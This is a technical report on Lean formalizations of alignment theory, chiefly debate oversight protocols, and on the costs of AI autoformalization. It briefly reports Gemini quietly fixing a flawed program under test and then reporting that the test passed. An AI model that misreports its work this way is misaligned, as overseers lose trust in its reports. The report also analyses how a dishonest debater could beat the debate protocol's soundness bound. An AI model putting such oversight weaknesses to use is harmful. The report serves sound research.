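Classical complexity theory has protocols in which a single prover convinces a weak verifier of the result of a very long computation. These protocols need a precise description of every step, and the main theorems behind them fail when the computation can consult a black-box oracle. Competition between two provers, Alice and Bob, avoids this problem. If the oracle always gave the same answer to a question, Alice could write out all T steps, Bob could point to a wrong one, and the verifier, Vera, would need to check only that step.

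With random answers, Alice can instead be slightly wrong about many probabilities. Suppose a plan passes only if 1,000 checks all return "yes", and each does so with probability 0.998. The plan passes about 14% of the time. If Alice states 0.999 for every check, the calculated pass rate is about 37%, even though each statement is off by only 0.001.

### The protocol

Each round of the debate produces the next bit of M's computation:

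1. Alice states a probability p̂ that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far.
2. Bob accepts this number or challenges it.
3. If Bob accepts, a random draw sets the bit to 1 with probability p̂, and the next round begins.
4. If Bob challenges, Vera puts the question to the oracle many times. Alice wins the debate if the share of "yes" answers is close to p̂, and Bob wins otherwise.

If Bob never challenges, the last bit decides the debate. Neither player should control the random draws, so in the paper each picks a number between 0 and 1 and the protocol uses the fractional part of the sum. If Alice picks 0.7 and Bob picks 0.6, the result is 0.3. The result is uniformly random as long as one player picks uniformly and the other picks without seeing that number.

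### The theorem and what it costs

The theorem needs a stability condition, so that small errors in the stated probabilities can't add up to a large one. M is K-Lipschitz at the oracle O if, for every other oracle O′,

$$\sup_x\big|P[M^{O}(x)=1]-P[M^{O'}(x)=1]\big| \;<\; K\,\sup_z\big|P[O(z)=1]-P[O'(z)=1]\big|.$$

Here x is the input, and M answers "yes" with probability above 2/3 if the correct answer is "yes" and below 1/3 if it is "no". Under these conditions the paper proves that:

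- if the correct answer is "yes", an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 (completeness);
- if it is "no", a dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 2/5 against an honest Bob (soundness);
- Vera asks the oracle O(K²) questions, and an honest prover needs time O(K²T log T).

The dishonest player may have unlimited computing power. Earlier theory on debate gave the honest player unlimited power too, which no real model has.

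The proof sets d to 150K, rounded up. An honest Alice samples the oracle often enough that, with probability at least 0.98, all her numbers are within 1/(8d) of the truth. If Bob never challenges, the debate is then a run of M with a slightly different oracle, and stability limits the effect on the answer to K/d, which is at most 1/150. If Bob does challenge one of these accurate numbers, Alice wins with probability at least 0.98. Her overall chance is therefore at least

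$$\Big(\frac23-\frac1{150}\Big)\Big(\frac{49}{50}\Big)^2\approx 0.634,$$

which is above 3/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes it more reliable. By Hoeffding's inequality, 231 debates are enough to push the chance of a wrong majority below 1%.

The number of answers needed from Vera doesn't grow with T, but the paper uses 192d² ln 100 samples, which for K = 1 means about 20 million answers to a single question. Much of this comes from a loose inequality, since Hoeffding's inequality would require only about 3.3 million. The theorem describes how the number of answers grows and isn't a practical estimate of the work human raters would have to do.

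Whether debate saves Vera anything also depends heavily on K. For the plan with 1,000 checks, K is in the hundreds, so a debate would save her nothing. K is much smaller for a majority vote over many questions if people mostly agree. If each question gets a "yes" 90% of the time, K stays below 2.5 however many questions there are. If opinion is split evenly, K is about 0.8√T for a vote on T questions, and debate loses its advantage once K grows as fast as √T.

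### How the Lean proof counts questions

An ordinary Lean function that received the oracle as an argument could call it any number of times, and no theorem about the function's output would reveal how many. Irving therefore defined a type of computation that does not contain the oracle. In simplified form:

```lean
inductive Comp (s : Set I) (α : Type)
  | pure'   : α → Comp s α
  | sample' : Prob β → (β → Comp s α) → Comp s α
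  | query'  : (o : I) → o ∈ s → Vector Bool n →
              Comp s α → Comp s α → Comp s α
```

A computation can return a result, draw a random value and continue, or ask a question. A question consists of the name of an oracle, a string of bits, and two continuations, one for each answer. Because questions are an explicit part of the computation, their number can appear in a theorem. Alice, Bob and Vera all consult the same human judgment, but the code labels each player's questions so that they can be counted separately.

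One round of the protocol then takes only a few lines:

```lean
def step (alice bob vera) (y : Vector Bool n) := do
  let p ← alice y
  if (← bob y p) then
    let x ← bernoulli p
    return .ok (y.cons x)
  else
    return .error (← vera y p)
```

Here `y` holds the bits so far, `bernoulli p` makes the random draw, and `.error` ends the debate with Vera's verdict. All the probability distributions have finite support.

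The project's README, Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, and the paper list several differences between the two versions.

| | Paper | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | Alice and Bob each contribute a number | Outside source of randomness |
| Cost | Running time and oracle questions | Oracle questions only |
| Soundness | Dishonest Alice wins at most 2/5 of the time | Honest Bob wins at least 3/5 of the time |
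| Constants | As above | Different |
| Deterministic debate, and debate where Alice also proposes the plan | Proved | Not included |

The third row shows only a difference in wording. When a forum member joked about "completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5", Irving replied that both numbers are probabilities of success and only need to exceed 1/2. For the constants, the paper's advice is "if unsure, trust the formalized constants".

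Another difference, which neither document lists, may matter more. The paper's proof replaces the oracle with one that answers each question with the probability Alice stated for it. That doesn't work if Alice states two different probabilities for the same question. Suppose the instructions put one evenly split question to raters two million times. The answer is "yes" if the first million replies contain more yeses than the second million, with a coin toss settling ties, and a separate draw with probability 0.6 succeeds. By symmetry, the chance of a "yes" is 0.3 for every oracle, so these instructions easily satisfy the stability condition with K = 1.

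A dishonest Alice can state 0.502 throughout the first million and 0.498 throughout the second. At K = 1 an honest Bob tolerates errors of up to about 0.003, so he will rarely challenge. The first million will then almost certainly contain more yeses than the second, and Alice will win about 60% of the time, above the theorem's limit of 40%.

The Lean version appears to avoid this problem. In its code, each player receives the whole string of earlier bits, so the question is different in every round, and an altered oracle may answer differently in each. Under this stricter reading, K for these instructions is at least 150, and the theorem gives no guarantee at K = 1. Treating the history of the debate as part of the question can also repair the paper's argument.

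Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the main purpose of the formalization was to learn Lean 4, and Irving called the theorem "fairly simple". But researchers still use the protocol, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adopts it as its model of debate with cross-examination. Anyone extending the Lean proof may first have to update it, because Reservoir's *debate* page lists a 2024 version of Mathlib, v4.8.0, as a dependency. The proof also assumes that an honest debater can predict human answers accurately, and it does not show whether trained models can.

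### Outcome indistinguishability

Irving's next formalization concerns prediction. A model gives each case x a probability distribution over a finite set Y of outcomes. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, proposed judging such a model by whether a given collection of tests can tell its simulated outcomes from real ones. If y is the real outcome and ŷ is drawn from the model's prediction, every test f in the collection has to satisfy

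$$\big|\mathbb{E}[f(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[f(x,\hat y)]\big|\le\varepsilon.$$

For the monitor in the audit, the outcome could be whether its verdict is right or wrong. One test might equal 1 when the request is about chemistry and the verdict is wrong, and 0 otherwise. A model passes this test if it predicts about as many mistakes on chemistry requests as the monitor makes.

Irving (2025), in *Outcome indistinguishability*, announced a Lean proof based on an algorithm from a 2022 paper by Dwork and others. The theorem is that for any collection of tests with values between −1 and 1, some circuit of size O(|Y| log |Y|/ε²) passes them all. A circuit here is a network of basic operations, including the tests, and each operation receives x and the outputs of earlier operations.

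The usual argument for such a bound explains the size. It starts with a model that gives all outcomes equal probability. Whenever real outcomes score more than ε higher than simulated ones on some test f, a correction multiplies the predicted probability of each outcome y by e^{εf(x,y)} and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. (If they score more than ε lower, it uses −f.) The KL divergence from the true distribution to the model starts at no more than ln |Y|, and Hoeffding's lemma, also used in the audit bound, implies that each correction lowers it by at least ε²/2. Since the divergence can't go below zero, there are at most 2 ln |Y|/ε² corrections, each of which evaluates a test on |Y| outcomes.

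With two outcomes and ε = 0.1, this means at most 138 corrections, no matter how many tests or different requests there are. But the expectations are over all traffic, so if only 1% of requests are about chemistry, the two sides of the chemistry test can't differ by more than 0.01, and every model passes it at ε = 0.1. A useful chemistry test might need ε = 0.001, which raises the limit to almost 1.4 million corrections.

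The 2022 paper also bounds how much data the algorithm needs, which depends on the number of tests. Irving left this bound out because later work needed only the existence of a small circuit. The Lean theorem therefore doesn't establish how many labeled cases developers need to find one. Irving said the circuits were for "downstream AI safety complexity theory", which probably included a debate protocol that appeared a month later.

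### Later oversight protocols

That protocol is prover-estimator debate, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025). It handles problems that break down repeatedly into smaller ones, even when both debaters have limited computing power. No Lean proof of it appears to be public. Its guarantee also has more conditions than the 2023 paper's. Irving lists stability, compactness, and the requirement that the first player knows how to answer the claims correctly.

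Newer protocols, including those in *Debate is efficient with your time*, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* and *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (all 2026), also seem to have only ordinary proofs so far. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) drops the second prover, because debate assumes that the two provers are equally able and that one of them is truthful.

Their single-prover protocols also need an assumption. In one version, the answer must stay the same when a small fraction ε of the human judgments change, so that the verifier can rely on spot checks. The plan with 1,000 checks would fail this condition too, since a single changed answer can reverse its result. The protocol of this kind with the fewest questions uses a number proportional to 1/ε, but it is secure only against provers with limited computing power.

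### Programs that read each other's code

Open-source game theory studies programs that can read each other's source code before they act. It has roots in alignment research, and Resolution, an alignment organization that Irving co-founded in 2026, lists it as an area of interest. The best-known example is FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

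Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, though this isn't obvious because each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. Let C be the statement that they both cooperate. By the definition of FairBot, "if C is provable, then C is true" is itself provable. By Löb's theorem, any statement for which this holds is provable, so both programs find a proof of C and cooperate. A real program can search only proofs up to some length, so extending the argument to real programs requires a version of the theorem with explicit limits on proof length.

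Arguments like this are easy to get wrong, and they get longer as the programs get more complicated. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) has a Lean theorem for each pair of programs in its table of outcomes. It covers programs that see all of each other's code and programs that see only part of it, and it uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. ModalAgents, an earlier 2026 Lean project by Berns, formalized a family of programs from the original research on this kind of cooperation.

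### The utility theorem

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a result from economics that often comes up in discussions of AI goals. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes. If the preferences satisfy four axioms, there is a utility function u such that an agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The axioms are:

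- completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries;
- transitivity: an agent that ranks p at least as high as q, and q at least as high as r, ranks p at least as high as r;
- independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order;
- continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixtures of p and r are better than q and some are worse.

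The construction sets u to 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst. Every other outcome gets the probability α at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability α and the worst with probability 1 − α. Suppose an AI assistant assigns 1 to finishing a task, 0.7 to asking for help and 0 to breaking something. It will go ahead without asking if its chance of success is 80%, but will ask for help if it is 60%. The theorem doesn't restrict what the agent wants, so an agent that prefers to break things can also satisfy the axioms.

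*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) presents a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem as a foundation for AI alignment. The classical theorem is true, but the paper's version of the continuity axiom is too strong. When lottery q ranks between lotteries p and r, the axiom requires some mixture of p and r to be better than q, even if q is exactly as good as p. So if q = p and p is strictly better than r, some mixture of p and r must be better than p itself. But the independence axiom implies that p is better than any such mixture, as Li also proves. Therefore, only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy all the printed axioms.

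The theorem as printed is correct but almost trivial, since a constant u represents total indifference. Running `#print axioms` wouldn't reveal this, because the faulty axiom is a hypothesis of the theorem and not an axiom of Lean. Li writes that preferences based on a utility function satisfy all the axioms, but the accompanying code proves only independence. Trying to prove continuity for the assistant above would have exposed the problem, because the proof fails when no lottery is better than finishing the task for certain. The usual fix is to apply the continuity axiom only when p is strictly better than q and q is strictly better than r.

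The part of the paper about AI is mostly definitions, and two of the conditions in its definition of an aligned AI don't mean what Li says they mean.

| Condition | Intended meaning | Actual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `deferencePrinciple` | The AI respects clear human preferences | If people rank q at least as high as p, the AI must rank p at least as high as q |
| `safetyConstraint` | The AI avoids catastrophic outcomes | For every lottery that risks catastrophe, some lottery is at least as good |

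If people's rankings are complete and transitive, the first condition is backwards. When people prefer a helpful answer to an insult, it requires the AI to rank the insult at least as high as the helpful answer. The second condition is always true, because every lottery is at least as good as itself. The definition also includes the faulty continuity axiom, so only an AI that ranks all outcomes equally can meet it.

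For reward learning, Li assumes as a Lean axiom that a reward model's preferences are complete and transitive if the model fits a consistent, non-empty set of comparisons. This axiom is false as printed, because the code lets a user supply a reward model's preferences separately from its utility function. For example, a model whose only preference is p over q fits a dataset containing just that comparison, but its preferences aren't complete. The axiom therefore leads to a contradiction, though here `#print axioms` would show that a proof depends on it.

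The paper also describes a program that extracts utilities from preferences. A comment gives sample results of 0.85 for Apple shares and 0.72 for Microsoft, but the function that should calculate the utilities is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome.

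## How well, and at what cost, can AI systems turn papers into checked proofs?

Most theorems from alignment research still have only ordinary proofs, and until recently the main obstacle to machine-checking them was the expert time required. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) lists how long some famous formalizations took: five years for the four color theorem, six for the odd order theorem, and eleven for the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres. In 2026, AI agents finished a project on that scale, a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 11 days. But the effort required has fallen much more for some parts of the work than for others.

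### Translating, proving and building the library

Formalizing a paper means translating its statements into Lean, finding proofs that Lean's kernel accepts, and adding whatever definitions and lemmas the library lacks. The audit bound needed no additions, but to formalize the debate theorem, Irving first had to define a type of computation that can query an oracle.

AI systems are strongest at finding proofs, because the kernel immediately shows whether an attempt works. In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) tested their system, Theo, on 32 random problems from PutnamBench, a collection of 672 university competition problems already stated in Lean. Theo proved all 32, from which the group estimates a success rate of at least 91.3% on the whole collection, with 95% confidence. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a specialized system from 2025, had solved 47 of the 672. Another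 recent system, Aleph, has solved 668, at an average cost of $68 per problem. On a separate benchmark of hard formalization problems, Axiom Math's Axiom Prover ranks first on the Lean website's leaderboard, with 264 solved.

Translation has no comparable signal, since Lean will accept a statement that means the wrong thing. People also make translation mistakes. Min and colleagues cite a review that corrected 118 mistakes in the 371 human-written problems of ProofNet, another benchmark.

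Library building is harder to measure. In Euclidean geometry, for example, one has to define points and lines, then angles and triangles, and then prove basic lemmas before stating an interesting theorem. The best method Min and colleagues knew of translated 71.4% of such theorems correctly, but people had already written the definitions and lemmas it relied on. They knew of no method that tried to produce those itself, though several of the systems below now try to.

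### How a current pipeline works

An agent that tries to formalize a whole research paper alone tends to lose its way. It changes a definition to rescue one proof and breaks ten others, or it proves lemmas that the paper never needed. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, divide the work among four kinds of agent, all of which work on one shared Lean file:

1. A planning agent reads the paper and writes a Lean statement for every definition, lemma and theorem, with `sorry` in place of each proof. Beside each result it puts the ordinary mathematical text and a list of the earlier results that the proof should use. These lists form a dependency graph.
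2. A reviewing agent compares the Lean version of each main theorem with the original. Nobody starts on the proofs until it finds no mismatch.
3. Proof agents work in parallel on results whose dependencies already have proofs. Each first looks for a mistake or a counterexample, and then tries to prove the statement, which it can't change.
4. An automatic check compiles each finished proof and rejects it if it breaks the rules of the file. One rule is that some later result must use every lemma, which catches agents that have drifted off the subject.
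5. A repair agent deals with the problems that the other agents report, and the cycle continues until no `sorry` remains.

If Mathlib had none of the results behind the audit bound, Markov's inequality and Hoeffding's lemma would be at the bottom of the graph, and two agents could prove them at the same time. A third agent could then prove Hoeffding's inequality, and a fourth could prove the audit bound.

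Failed proofs often expose a bad statement. In one case, a proof agent tried particular values in an estimate and got 1 ≤ 0, which showed that the estimate was missing a hypothesis. In another, an upper bound on an infinite sum held even when the sum diverged, because Mathlib assigns the value 0 to divergent sums, as it does to undefined integrals. The repair agent added the hypothesis that the sum converges.

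*LeanMarathon* formalized seven main theorems from two recent number theory papers. It proved 258 lemmas and theorems in all, with no `sorry` and no extra axioms. The three runs cost $257, $189 and $624 at GPT-5.5 API prices, or about $4 per result. Even with agents working in parallel, the longest run took about 41 hours. Aristotle, a commercial system, failed on both papers after tens of hours.

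Nobody helped the agents during these runs, but the designers had already improved the system after watching earlier runs on one of the two papers. For example, they found that agents relied on automatic proof searches that could run almost without limit, so they restored Lean's time limit. The agents might therefore have more trouble with a paper the designers had never seen.

### Five hundred supervised hours

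Three of *LeanMarathon*'s designers had previously built *AI4SLT*, the Lean library that contains Dudley's theorem, with far more human involvement. Zhang and colleagues spent about 500 hours supervising Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.5, to produce about 30,000 lines, or about one line per minute of supervision.

The humans studied what Mathlib offered, chose a strategy for each proof and split the big theorems into lemmas. The agent then wrote the Lean. When it received loose instructions that didn't point to the relevant lemmas, its first attempt failed about 70% of the time. The group reduced this to about 15% by writing a task file for each job, with four parts:

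- the exact Lean statement to prove, along with a version in ordinary language;
- the names and locations of existing lemmas that the proof would need;
- a step-by-step plan, phrased in terms of Lean tactics rather than textbook mathematics;
- firm limits on what the agent could do.

Both percentages are rough figures from the group's own experience, not from a controlled experiment. The supervisors presumably also got better with practice.

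Running the agent again with the same task file almost never helped. The supervisors had to work out what the file was missing. Extending an inequality about entropy from very smooth functions to a wider class took four versions of the file. The first version specified "a Fatou-type argument". Fatou's lemma compares the integral of a limit with the limit of the integrals, but Mathlib's version requires functions that are never negative, and entropy involves t ln t, which is negative for t between 0 and 1. The second version listed useful lemmas and the third split off part of the argument, but neither addressed the negative values. The fourth explained how to shift the function upward first, which works because t ln t never falls below about −0.37. With that version, the agent succeeded on its first attempt.

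The group also estimated how much help each part of the library had needed:

| Human contribution | Share of the library |
|---|---|
| None | About 15% |
| A sketch, with the AI filling in the details | About 30% |
| A full proof in ordinary language | About 40% |
| Direct intervention | About 15% |

For more than half of the library, a person either wrote out the whole argument or had to step in. The group says that the agent handled Lean's tactics well and that the slow part was spelling out arguments that textbooks compress into one sentence. The last row includes three false statements that the agent kept trying to prove until a person found counterexamples.

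According to the published paper, current models may no longer need the list of existing lemmas, so these figures could already be partly out of date.

### What changed in 2026

Zhang's Q-learning formalization, published in November 2025, was a one-person project of about 10,000 lines. Within a year, automatic systems were producing formalizations of that size from a single optimization paper.

In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) ran their system on 20 such papers totalling 411 pages. It produced 110,910 lines of Lean, about 270 per page, and every project compiled without a `sorry`. One of the papers, Nesterov's five-page 1983 article on the accelerated method described earlier, became 2,107 lines. The largest project had 15,639 lines.

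Four experts then compared the Lean statements with the papers, two to a paper. They judged 473 of the 494 items faithful, or 95.7%. The 21 unfaithful items were all in seven of the papers, and in the worst only 18 of 24 items were faithful. One possible reason is that the system can add an assumption to a statement it has repeatedly failed to prove. This is sometimes right, because papers do leave assumptions out, but it can also weaken the theorem.

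Bai and colleagues did not give a cost in dollars. The runs used about 2.2 billion tokens, an average of 111 million per paper, with a range from 11 million to 275 million. These figures leave out much of the library building, because the system started with a convex analysis library that the group had prepared by having another AI system formalize part of a textbook. Token use also varied by model. On three of the papers, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-5.6-Terra both proved all 81 items, but DeepSeek's model used 3.4 times as many tokens.

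Theo goes further in building missing definitions automatically. Before it translates a theorem, it lists the concepts that Mathlib lacks and writes several candidate definitions of each. It then tests the candidates by trying to prove well-known facts about them. For example, with a good definition of the median of a list, it should be easy to prove that the median of a single number is that number. Other agents translate the Lean code back into English without access to its comments and compare the result with the original.

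Soltani Moakhar and colleagues used Theo on the main theorems of seven papers, five of them from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. At per-token prices, the papers would have cost between $438 and $4,527 each, and $13,681 in total. The group paid about $1,200 for six months of flat-rate subscriptions. The higher total is probably a safer basis for budgeting a similar project, because subscription terms can change.

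Only two of the seven developments use just Lean's standard axioms. The other five add 11 axioms in total. Most of these are results that the papers cite from earlier work, but one assumes a step whose proof in the paper turned out to be invalid. The proofs in these five developments are therefore conditional on the added axioms, unlike those in *AI4SLT*.

The most expensive of the seven was a 2010 learning theory paper about data from a mixture of two normal distributions. Theo proved that the averages of x, x², and so on up to x⁶ determine the parameters of the mixture. It did not prove the paper's main result, that an efficient algorithm can learn those parameters, because proofs about algorithms are a known limitation of the system. This would be a serious restriction in alignment, where many theorems concern the resources that a training method or an oversight protocol needs.

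*PaperFormalizer* (2026) reviews a paper in ordinary language before writing any Lean, and asks the paper's author whenever a statement has more than one sensible reading or a main result needs a substantial change. Its designers tried it on three of their own papers. For one, on the effects of treatments in extreme events, it wrote about 26,000 lines and proved all seven results, but only after the authors had accepted repairs to five of them. It also recorded 94 places where it had to choose one reading of the text. In the second paper, all 12 results held as printed. In the third, it proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired.

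*PaperFormalizer* does not report the hours or money involved. The hours would be especially useful to know because an author has to make these decisions.

*VALG* handles an earlier stage of research, when the theorem is still unsettled. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave it nine problems based on open questions from COLT 2026, a learning theory conference. It produced theorems that matched the scope of the question for two problems, and special cases or results with extra conditions for the other seven. All the proofs are in ordinary language, and only other AI agents had to accept them, so they would still need to go through a system like those above to be machine-checked.

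The cheapest project used a very simple setup. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes how a single coding agent formalized a large part of a topology textbook, writing about 130,000 lines in two weeks for about $100 in subscription fees. A short script resent the same instructions whenever the agent's screen had not changed for a minute, which happened between 1,000 and 2,000 times. One theorem took the agent about 20 hours and over 10,000 lines.

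The agent worked in Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant, so the results can't be used directly in Lean. It had not finished the book by early January 2026. At one point it threw away 9,000 lines, more than a day's work, and Urban added a rule against doing so.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. It depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

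According to a timeline that Anthropic released with the proof, the only Lean people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem, though they also commented occasionally on priorities. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, holds a five-year grant for the same task. Buzzard thinks the result teaches us nothing new about mathematics but shows that AI-written formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon".

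The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The project succeeded after the move to Prove2Me, a platform whose developers include members of DAPLab at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Agents use the tree to choose what to prove next, and they can search plain-language descriptions of earlier results. Statements and proofs are in separate files, which makes compiling faster. The approach is much like *LeanMarathon*'s on a far larger scale, so shared records of the dependencies seem to matter about as much as the model.

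Anthropic did not publish the cost. The agents produced about six billion output tokens with an internal model that has no public price. At the $30 per million that *LeanMarathon* assumed for GPT-5.5, the output alone would cost about $180,000. The full bill could be several times higher, since about 95% of the cost of Theo's two most recent runs came from storing and rereading earlier text. Smaller projects need much less. For example, agents on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

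The proofs in alignment papers are short compared with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The difficulty is more likely to be in the papers' definitions, which are newer and which fewer people have examined.

### Lines, people, time and money

A dash in this table means that no figure appears to be public.

| Project | Lines | Human work | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI4SLT* | About 30,000 | About 500 hours | — | — |
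| Urban's topology | About 130,000 | One person, hours — | 2 weeks | About $100 in subscriptions |
| *LeanMarathon*, two papers | 23,105 | None during the runs | 12, 12 and 41 hours | $1,070 at per-token prices |
| Theo, seven papers | 14,831 and 5,713 for two of them | Expert review, hours — | About 6 months | About $1,200 paid, $13,681 at per-token prices |
| *Paper2Lean*, 20 papers | 110,910 | Four reviewers, hours — | — | 2.2 billion tokens, dollars — |
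| *PaperFormalizer*, one paper | About 26,000 | Authors' decisions, hours — | — | — |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | Occasional instructions | 11 days | 6 billion output tokens, dollars — |
| Vinogradov's theorem | — | — | 3 days | Three personal subscriptions, dollars — |

Line count is a poor measure of a proof's value. Theo's proof of a 2026 result in geometry has 14,831 lines, while Aleph's proof of the same result, from the same two outside assumptions, has about 33,000. The longer proof doesn't establish anything more, and it is probably harder to maintain.

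*AI4SLT* is the only project in the table with a published number of human hours. The other projects look cheaper than they were because their figures leave out people's time, which can easily cost more than the computing. At $50 an hour, for example, the 500 hours behind *AI4SLT* would cost $25,000, more than 20 times the price of *LeanMarathon*'s three runs.

### Reviewing the statements

The best figures on how much time human review takes come from *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026), which describes using AI agents to turn a logic textbook into 85,000 lines of Lean. The agents did most of the writing, but human experts still spent about six person-months on the project, dealing with more than 600 issues and rewriting roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. At 160 hours per person-month,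 that is about three hours for each of the 327 textbook items in the final collection.

One error shows why the work took so long. Logicians can conclude "everyone passed" from "x passed" only if x stands for an arbitrary person. In the textbook, this condition comes at the end of a long definition, and the agent left it out. Lean accepted the faulty rule, and the earlier checks did not catch it. Agents later repeatedly failed to prove a theorem that relied on the rule, and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. An expert finally traced the problem to the missing condition.

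Feng and colleagues also turned the textbook into a test for AI models. A model gets an item from the book, along with all the Lean code the item depends on, and has to write the matching definitions and statements. The best of 17 models scored 20.3%. This score and *Paper2Lean*'s 95.7% measure different things. The test automatically compares a model's answer with one reference version and can reject a correct answer written in another form. *Paper2Lean* used several rounds of checking and repair, and its human judges accepted any faithful version.

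Review can take much less work for someone who wants to rely on only one theorem. They need to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses, because a mistake in the statement of an intermediate lemma does no harm if the kernel accepts the final proof. That is a few lines for the audit bound, but a theorem about a new kind of protocol may use many definitions, each of which can go wrong like the rule for "everyone".

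### Keeping the code usable

A formalization also has to remain useful as other work builds on it. *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (Pan, Szegedy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight subjects, including Markov chains and covering numbers. AI models wrote the basic definitions for each subject from a textbook. Another agent then tried to use those definitions to state five layers of later results, from simple properties to research-level theorems.

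Only 25% to 50% of the sets of definitions worked for every later statement. With the others, the agent had to revise a definition, write a workaround or state something unfaithfully. The success rate, averaged over the models, rose to as much as 77.5% when the researchers first rewrote the textbook's definitions to make unstated conventions explicit. Much of the trouble therefore comes from the source text, and authors could reduce it by writing more explicit definitions.

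A bad definition takes more work to fix the later it is found, because every result that depends on it may need to change. Pan and colleagues found a way to flag bad definitions early. An agent states a few basic properties of the new definitions, without proving them, and a second model uses these to judge whether the definitions will cause problems. Stating the properties cost about 11% as much as writing the definitions.

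Changes to Mathlib create further work. Its contributors regularly rename lemmas and improve definitions, which can break proofs in other projects. There seem to be no published figures on how much work the repairs take. Projects can fall behind quickly. Irving's debate proof, for example, still uses Lean v4.8.0, 22 numbered releases behind the *Paper2Lean* projects, which use Lean 4.30.

A project can avoid these repairs by staying on an old version, but then it can't use newer results. AI agents can probably do most of the updating, because the compiler identifies each broken proof and the agent can keep trying until the proof compiles. But if an update changes a definition that a theorem's statement uses, the same statement may still compile but mean something slightly different, so someone has to review it again.

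## What does a checked proof leave uncertain?

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement almost certainly follows from its definitions and hypotheses. Readers still have to ask whether the statement matches what its author meant, whether the check worked, and whether the theorem applies to a real system. For alignment, most of the doubt is about the last question.

### Statements that are false or mean something else

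While building the *AI4SLT* library, Zhang and colleagues caught three false statements that had survived several rounds of the AI checking its own work. One required a limit on how much the covering number can grow when the radius of the balls is halved, for any set that finitely many balls of each radius can cover, but no such limit exists. A set of 1,000 points, each 0.15 away from every other, needs 1,000 balls of radius 0.1 but only one of radius 0.2. With a million such points, the set needs a million balls of radius 0.1 and still only one of radius 0.2.

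Another statement was that an integral is at most the area of a rectangle, which can be false when the function both rises and falls. For example, the integral of x(1 − x) from 0 to 1 is 1/6, but a rectangle with the function's height at the left end has area 0. The remaining statement was that at least one of two alternatives holds, but both are false for some parameter values.

The agent proved none of the three and kept reporting a `sorry` and proposing larger and larger rewrites. Zhang and colleagues now recommend that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and recheck any statement whose `sorry` persists.

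A true statement with the wrong meaning is more dangerous than a false one, because Lean will accept its proof. For example, Li's utility theorem covers only agents that are indifferent between all lotteries. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, or redefine the natural numbers so that a file only appears to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathlib's maintainers have checked its statements of several famous problems. Alignment has no comparable set of agreed statements, so an expert has to compare each new theorem with its source.

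AI systems may also replace a hard problem with an easier one. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes giving an early version of Gemini a deliberately flawed sorting program and asking it to write a test. Gemini corrected the program while writing the test, then reported that the test had passed.

A statement can also change after people have reviewed it. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) warns that a project can keep compiling, with no `sorry` and a clean axiom list, while a hypothesis or definition silently changes meaning. The paper's project automatically compares the names and number of each main theorem's hypotheses with a reference document, but people and AI reviewers must still judge whether those hypotheses mean the same as the textbook's.

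### When Lean's answer is zero

Some of the easiest mistakes to miss come from the values that Lean code gives to quantities that are infinite or undefined. *AI4SLT* defines metric entropy, the logarithm of the covering number, roughly like this:

```lean
def metricEntropy (eps : ℝ) (s : Set A) : ℝ :=
  match coveringNumber eps s with
  | ⊤ => 0
  | (n : ℕ) => if n ≤ 1 then 0 else Real.log n
```

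The symbol `⊤` stands for infinity. A set that no finite number of balls can cover therefore has an entropy of 0, the same as a set that fits inside one ball. Dudley's theorem bounds an expected supremum by a multiple of the integral of the square root of this entropy, so without further hypotheses the bound would be 0 in some cases where it should be infinite.

Suppose someone tosses infinitely many fair coins. Let X_k be +1 if toss k is heads and −1 if it is tails, let X₀ = 0, and put the points 0, 1, 2, … at distance 1 from each other. With probability one, some toss is heads, so the supremum of the X_k is 1. Each difference X_j − X_k is sub-Gaussian with constant at most 2, so the theorem's σ is √2 and the factor in front of the integral is 12√2 · √2 = 24.

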